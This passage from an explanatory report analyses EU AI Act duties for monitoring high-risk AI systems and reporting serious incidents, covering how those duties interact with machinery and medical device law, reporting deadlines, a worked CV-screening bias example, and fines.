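The Commission must now write the replacement rules into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (not Annex III of the AI Act). Monitoring may fit awkwardly there, because that annex mainly sets requirements for the design and construction of machines, such as guards and emergency stops, whereas companies monitor machines after selling them. The Commission will have to turn a continuing duty on the manufacturer into a health and safety requirement. It must also decide how far a law about physical safety can reflect the AI Act's concern with fundamental rights.

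Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those made for the AI Act. Under Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, a system that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. But Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* argues that standards cannot create protections that the legislation does not guarantee, and calls the wait for the new requirements a "two-year limbo".

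The point about standards is right, but the period without AI rules for machinery is less unusual than it sounds. The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* by the testing company Intertek, and its AI additions must follow by 2 August 2028. The rules for AI in Section A products start to apply that same day, so leaving machinery in Section A would not have brought protection any sooner. The risk is that the Commission finishes late, because machine makers will have no duty equivalent to Article 72 until the Commission writes one, whereas Article 72 will take effect for medical devices in August 2028 without further legislation.

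### What Article 2(13) could change

Industries that remain in Section A may get some relief through Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where product law protects people equally well. The Commission must use this power by 2 August 2027, through delegated acts (secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block), without lowering the overall level of protection.

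The power extends to Article 17, including its rule that quality management must cover monitoring. Limiting that rule would change little, because the provider would still need a monitoring system and plan under Article 72. A device maker would manage them through the quality system that device law already requires.

Limits on other articles could matter more. If the Commission limited the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19, providers could lose their most regular source of data but would still have to monitor their systems. The power does not cover deployers' duties in Article 26, so hospitals would still have to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform its provider.

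It isn't clear how much the Commission will find to limit. The Digital Omnibus accepts in recital 5 that some product laws may already give equal protection, but in recital 37 it describes the AI Act as adding to those laws "without duplicating them". In device law, the safety-related parts of risk management seem to be the best candidates for limits. Bias and human oversight are much weaker candidates, given the MDCG's view that device law does not explicitly address AI-specific risks.

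The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on combining the AI Act with Section A laws. The required topics include general documentation, risk management and quality management, but not Article 72(4). Advice on combining monitoring plans may therefore not appear until the template guidance a month later.

### Should devices follow machinery?

The European Parliament's amendments of 26 March 2026 went much further than machinery. They would have removed Section A and moved its laws to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026). MedTech Europe, the medical device industry's association, reports that the Council's preference for parallel requirements prevailed. It now sees the revision of the device regulations as the place to continue the argument.

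The European Commission proposed that revision in December 2025, including a change to Annex I that would move devices to Section B. Device rules would then become the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's overall proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council must also agree before anything changes, so for now devices remain in Section A.

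The industry mainly argues that the AI Act duplicates existing requirements. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker already has to prove clinical validity and carry out surveillance, and MedTech Europe argues that a separate pathway for the AI would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". The burden would fall largely on small and medium-sized firms, which make up around 90% of the more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, according to the European Commission.

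Opponents think patients would lose protection. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued against Parliament's amendments because AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful obligations attached to it. It did not accept that copying AI Act requirements into device law would close the gap. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, also warned against a "sector exit". Its members have a commercial interest in testing, as MedTech Europe's members do in lighter regulation.

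The industry's argument about duplication is weak for monitoring. Article 72(4) already allows a single system and plan, and device law does not clearly require most of the remaining work, such as checking women's results in the stroke example. The argument is stronger for assessments and paperwork, but legislators could reduce that duplication without removing the monitoring duty.

If devices do move to Section B, the effect on Article 72 will depend heavily on the wording. For civil aviation, which is also in Section B, the Digital Omnibus only requires the Commission to take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 "into account" when it adopts certain rules, and Article 72 is not in that section. For machinery, the wording names Article 72 and requires the Commission to reflect it by a fixed date. Using the machinery wording for devices would preserve most of what Article 72 adds to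 device surveillance, whereas using the aviation wording could lose much of it.

Device makers will need a surveillance plan under device law either way, so they can put the AI Act measures in a clearly marked section of it and revise that section if the law changes.

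## From a monitoring finding to a correction or an incident report

When monitoring reveals a problem, the provider must assess how serious it is to determine what the Act requires. The provider may only need to record the finding and revise its risk assessment, or it may have to withdraw the system from the market or report to an authority within days.

### From a note in the file to a recall

Providers handle many findings internally. If the system still complies with the Act, the provider only has to record the finding and update its risk assessment.

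Article 20(1) applies once providers consider, or "have reason to consider", that a system does not comply with the Act. They must then immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it back from existing customers or out of service. "Reason to consider" is an objective standard, so a provider that holds a year of skewed results cannot avoid the duty by showing that no manager read them.

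Under Article 20(2), a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority, even if nobody has been harmed.

| What the provider finds | What it must do | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| A new or larger risk, but the system still complies | Update the risk assessment and, if necessary, the safeguards | Nobody outside the company |
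| The system does not comply | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately | Distributors and, where applicable, deployers, importers and the authorised representative |
| The system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Investigate the causes immediately, with the deployer that reported the problem, if any | The market surveillance authority and any notified body that certified the system |
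| A serious incident | Report, investigate and correct | Normally the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |

A single finding can trigger several of these duties.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system counts as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the definition because its undefined or vague terms make it hard to design reporting procedures.

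The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The table gives the four harms and their time limits, along with the interpretation in the Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

| Harm | Interpretation in the draft | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
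| (a) Death or serious harm to a person's health | Includes hospital treatment, temporary or permanent impairment and serious psychological illness | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes the loss of records that nobody can reliably restore, or of equipment that takes years to replace | 2 days |
| (c) Infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale | 15 days |
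| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, damage that makes it unusable for its purpose and exceeds 5% of the purchase price | 15 days |

The limit is also 2 days for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in at least two Member States other than the one where it originated or where the responsible company is based. The same practice by one operator in at least three Member States at once also qualifies. In the Commission's view, the 2-day limit applies only if the event is also a serious incident.

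The Commission interprets "indirectly" broadly. It asks whether the harm would probably have happened without the incident or malfunction, so an intervening human decision does not break the causal link. Its examples include a doctor who relies on an incorrect AI analysis of a scan and chooses the wrong treatment, and an employer that considers only the candidates left after a recruitment system has discarded qualified people because of their gender or ethnicity. The Commission would exclude harm caused by wrong and unexpected use, but not harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

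For fundamental rights, however, the draft is narrower than the Act. The Commission adds the large-scale condition because authorities might otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That aim is sensible, but the word "serious" appears in points (a), (b) and (d) of the Act's definition and not in (c), and a court could conclude that the legislators left it out on purpose. The condition is also hard to reconcile with one of the draft's own examples of indirect harm, in which a single person is refused a loan because of an incorrect credit score. A provider that does not report because few people were affected is therefore taking a risk, and may have to inform the authority under Article 20(2) anyway.

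The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of the guidance by early December 2026. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces a Commission plan to develop it during 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, after the Digital Omnibus had become law. The draft still needed a lot of work after the consultation. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) points out its numerous placeholders, and the sentence on when to involve notified bodies stops at a colon. More importantly, the Commission never explains when a provider "becomes aware" of an incident, although every time limit depends on it.

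### When the clock starts

*Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. A provider that establishes this link on day four cannot wait until day fifteen. After a death, a suspected link is enough to trigger the report.

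The 15-day reporting limit makes sense only if a provider is "aware" of a serious incident once it knows about the harm and that the AI system may be involved. The provider then has up to 15 days to investigate the link. An event is a serious incident only if the system led to it, so on a strict reading a provider could not be aware of one until it knew about the link. The limit would then have no effect, because a provider that knows about the link must report immediately.

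The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, has separate fields for the date of detection and the date on which the company became aware of "reportability". This suggests that the reporting period could start some days after the provider first detected a problem. Until the Commission clarifies the point, it is safer to count from detection.

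The time limits also refer to when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. This probably means a deployer that reports in the provider's place. Under the draft guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident has 24 hours to tell the provider, and must take over the provider's duties if it gets no answer within another 24 hours. But an authority could read the phrase to mean that the provider's time starts running when the deployer finds out. A contract that requires the deployer to notify the provider the same day would reduce the time lost.

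Providers can report before they have all the facts, because Article 73(5) allows an incomplete initial report. The draft form includes an option for a final report concluding that the incident was not reportable, and according to the form, submitting it is not an admission that the system failed. Reporting early still has a downside, because the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, and Latham & Watkins note that these can include recalls and sales bans.

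After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. Article 73(6) forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider informs the authorities first. The Commission's draft guidance extends this to changes in general, including software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. Routine maintenance could therefore breach the rule. For example, a provider that retrains its model every night, as in Ferrario's hospital example, could within hours destroy the version that caused the harm.

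This need not conflict with the duty to correct a system immediately, because the provider must inform the authorities but does not have to wait for their permission. The provider can save a copy of the model, settings and logs, tell them what it is about to change, and make the correction the same day.

### Where another law or authority takes over

For AI in medical devices, Article 73(10) limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental-rights law, since device law has its own reporting system for deaths and injuries. If the stroke-detection tool misses a stroke and the patient suffers lasting damage, the manufacturer reports that under device law. If the tool performs so much worse for women that it breaches equality law, the manufacturer must also report under the AI Act, to an authority the Member State has chosen for this purpose.

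Article 73(9) also limits reporting to fundamental-rights breaches for Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. In the draft, the Commission lists the directive on critical entities, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and the Digital Operational Resilience Act for finance as such laws. It concludes that providers of AI for electricity, water, gas and similar infrastructure have to report only these breaches under the AI Act. One of its examples is a system that rations electricity using a proxy for household income and keeps cutting off poorer areas.

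That conclusion goes further than the article, whose test is whether the *provider* is subject to the other law. A software company that sells a control system to a water utility may not be subject to it, even though the utility is. In the same draft, the Commission tells providers to treat a customer's irreversible outage, reported under NIS2, as a serious incident under the AI Act too. If whole sectors were exempt, that advice would make little sense, and the two-day limit for critical infrastructure would rarely apply.

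Makers of other Section A products, such as lifts and toys, get no reduction and may have to report the same event twice. The Commission has promised to explain how the AI Act fits with product law, data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers of products with digital elements 24 hours to send an early warning when attackers exploit a vulnerability, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting platform forwards these to ENISA and national cybersecurity teams but not to the AI authorities, so one notification may not cover both laws.

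Under Article 75(1a), added in July 2026, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises report to that office instead of a national authority, within the same time limits. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on its own general-purpose model would report to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds one on another company's model would report to the national authority.

The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a provider based in Ireland causes an incident in Portugal, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) does not require it to inform the Portuguese one.

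### The CV-screening alert, day by day

Suppose the CV-screening provider launched its tool in January 2028, sells it in one Member State and supplies it as an online service. Group B, whose shortlisting rate fell from 18% to 15%, consists of women. On 1 March the provider released an update.

| Date in 2028 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 April | The review of March's data triggers the alert. The provider records it and saves a copy of the model, settings and logs. |
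| 5 April | Comparisons within each employer show the same drop at most of them, so a changed mix of applicants is not the explanation. |
| 6 April | Engineers find that the update lowers the scores of people with gaps in their employment, who are more often women. |
| 7 April | Lawyers conclude that a breach of discrimination law is likely. The provider sends an initial report, informs the employers and then goes back to the February version. |
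| 14 April | Last day for the authority to take appropriate measures. |
| 18 April | Last day for the report if the provider became aware on 3 April. |
| 2 May | Data from 8 to 30 April show the ratio back at about 0.90. |
| 12 May | The provider sends the final report with the cause, the revised risk assessment and a new test for employment gaps before each release. |

The legal decision on 7 April is the hardest step. Under EU law, a neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The provider has found no evidence that employment gaps predict poor performance, so a justification looks unlikely. But only a court could settle the question, and Article 73 does not specify how certain a provider must be that somebody broke the law, since it relaxes the standard only for the causal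 link. Waiting for a judgment would make the reporting time limits pointless, so it is sensible to submit an initial report.

It is also unclear whether the large-scale condition is met, because the Commission gives no number. At the old rate, the tool would have shortlisted 1,080 women in March instead of 900. A shortfall of 180 women in a month, spread over many employers, looks like enough to report.

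Acting quickly also protects applicants. About 200 women apply each day, and the faulty version shortlists six fewer of them than the old one would. Waiting until 18 April to report and correct the tool would have kept more than 60 more women off the shortlist.

If the provider sold the tool in several countries, the case could count as a widespread infringement. A two-day deadline counted from the alert would fall on 5 April, before the engineers had found the cause, so the provider would probably have to base its initial report on the statistics alone.

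### Does it pay not to look?

A competitor might release the same faulty update on 1 March but never compare the tool's results for men and women. No single employer has enough applicants to notice the gap. In September a rejected applicant complains to an equality body, and the competitor hears about it on 2 October. If it reports by 17 October, it can argue that it met the 15-day limit, just like the provider that acted in April. By then the tool has shortlisted about 1,260 fewer women, compared with about 220 in the monitored case. The logs from March may also be gone, because the minimum retention period is six months.

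Taken alone, Article 73 gives providers a reason to monitor less. The reporting deadline runs from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, and the text does not add "or should have become aware". A provider that monitors well creates a dated record of what it knew, which an authority can use against it. Its report may also create legal trouble for customers who are employers, since they are answerable to job applicants for discrimination. For a fundamental-rights incident, the authority must inform the bodies that enforce equality law, and those bodies can obtain the documentation through the authority.

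On paper, however, other parts of the Act make it better for a provider to look for problems. The competitor has broken Article 72 every month since March, whether or not its report was on time. If it had the relevant data but did not analyse it, it probably also had "reason to consider" the tool non-compliant, which is the test in Article 20. When setting a fine, authorities must take into account negligence, the length of the infringement and whether the company reported it itself.

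In practice, the answer depends on whether authorities ask about monitoring. The draft form would show a long gap between the incident and its detection, but it has no question about how the provider discovered the incident or why its monitoring missed it. The Commission could add one, and could also state in the final guidance that a provider counts as aware once monitoring that complies with Article 72 would have revealed the incident. That may stretch the wording of Article 73, but it would leave a provider worse off for discovering an incident late than for discovering it early.

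### Supervision and fines

Article 99(4) sets a maximum fine of €15 million or, if higher, 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the provisions it lists. Articles 72 and 73 are not listed, so national authorities can fine a failure to monitor only indirectly. They can do so through Article 16, which is listed and requires providers to have a quality management system that complies with Article 17. Article 17(1)(h) makes monitoring part of that system, so a provider that does not monitor lacks a compliant one.

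This indirect route works less well for a missed incident report. Article 17(1)(i) requires *procedures* for reporting, and a company could have excellent procedures and still hide an incident. Latham & Watkins state without qualification that the €15 million or 3% maximum applies to breaches of the reporting duty, but the list does not clearly support this. Article 99(1) partly fills the gap by requiring Member States to set penalties for any infringement of the Act, though these may vary by country. Failing to correct a system is easier to punish because Article 16 refers directly to Article 20.

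For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the SME category. The 3% limit is the lower one for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A small firm with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces at most €600,000, rather than €15 million.

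The AI Office can punish a breach of Article 72 or 73 directly, because Article 75c(4) lets it fine an infringement of "any applicable provision", including those not listed in Article 99(4). Two companies with near-identical CV-screening tools could therefore hide the same kind of incident and face different penalties because only one of them built the underlying model.

Before it finds a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings, and it can accept binding commitments instead of continuing the case. To enforce an order, it can impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €1.4 million a day for a company with annual sales of €10 billion. It has five years to act. For a continuing infringement, that period starts on the day the infringement ends, so a provider that neglects monitoring for years cannot argue that the early years are too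 old to count. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on the more detailed rules the Commission has drafted for these proceedings.
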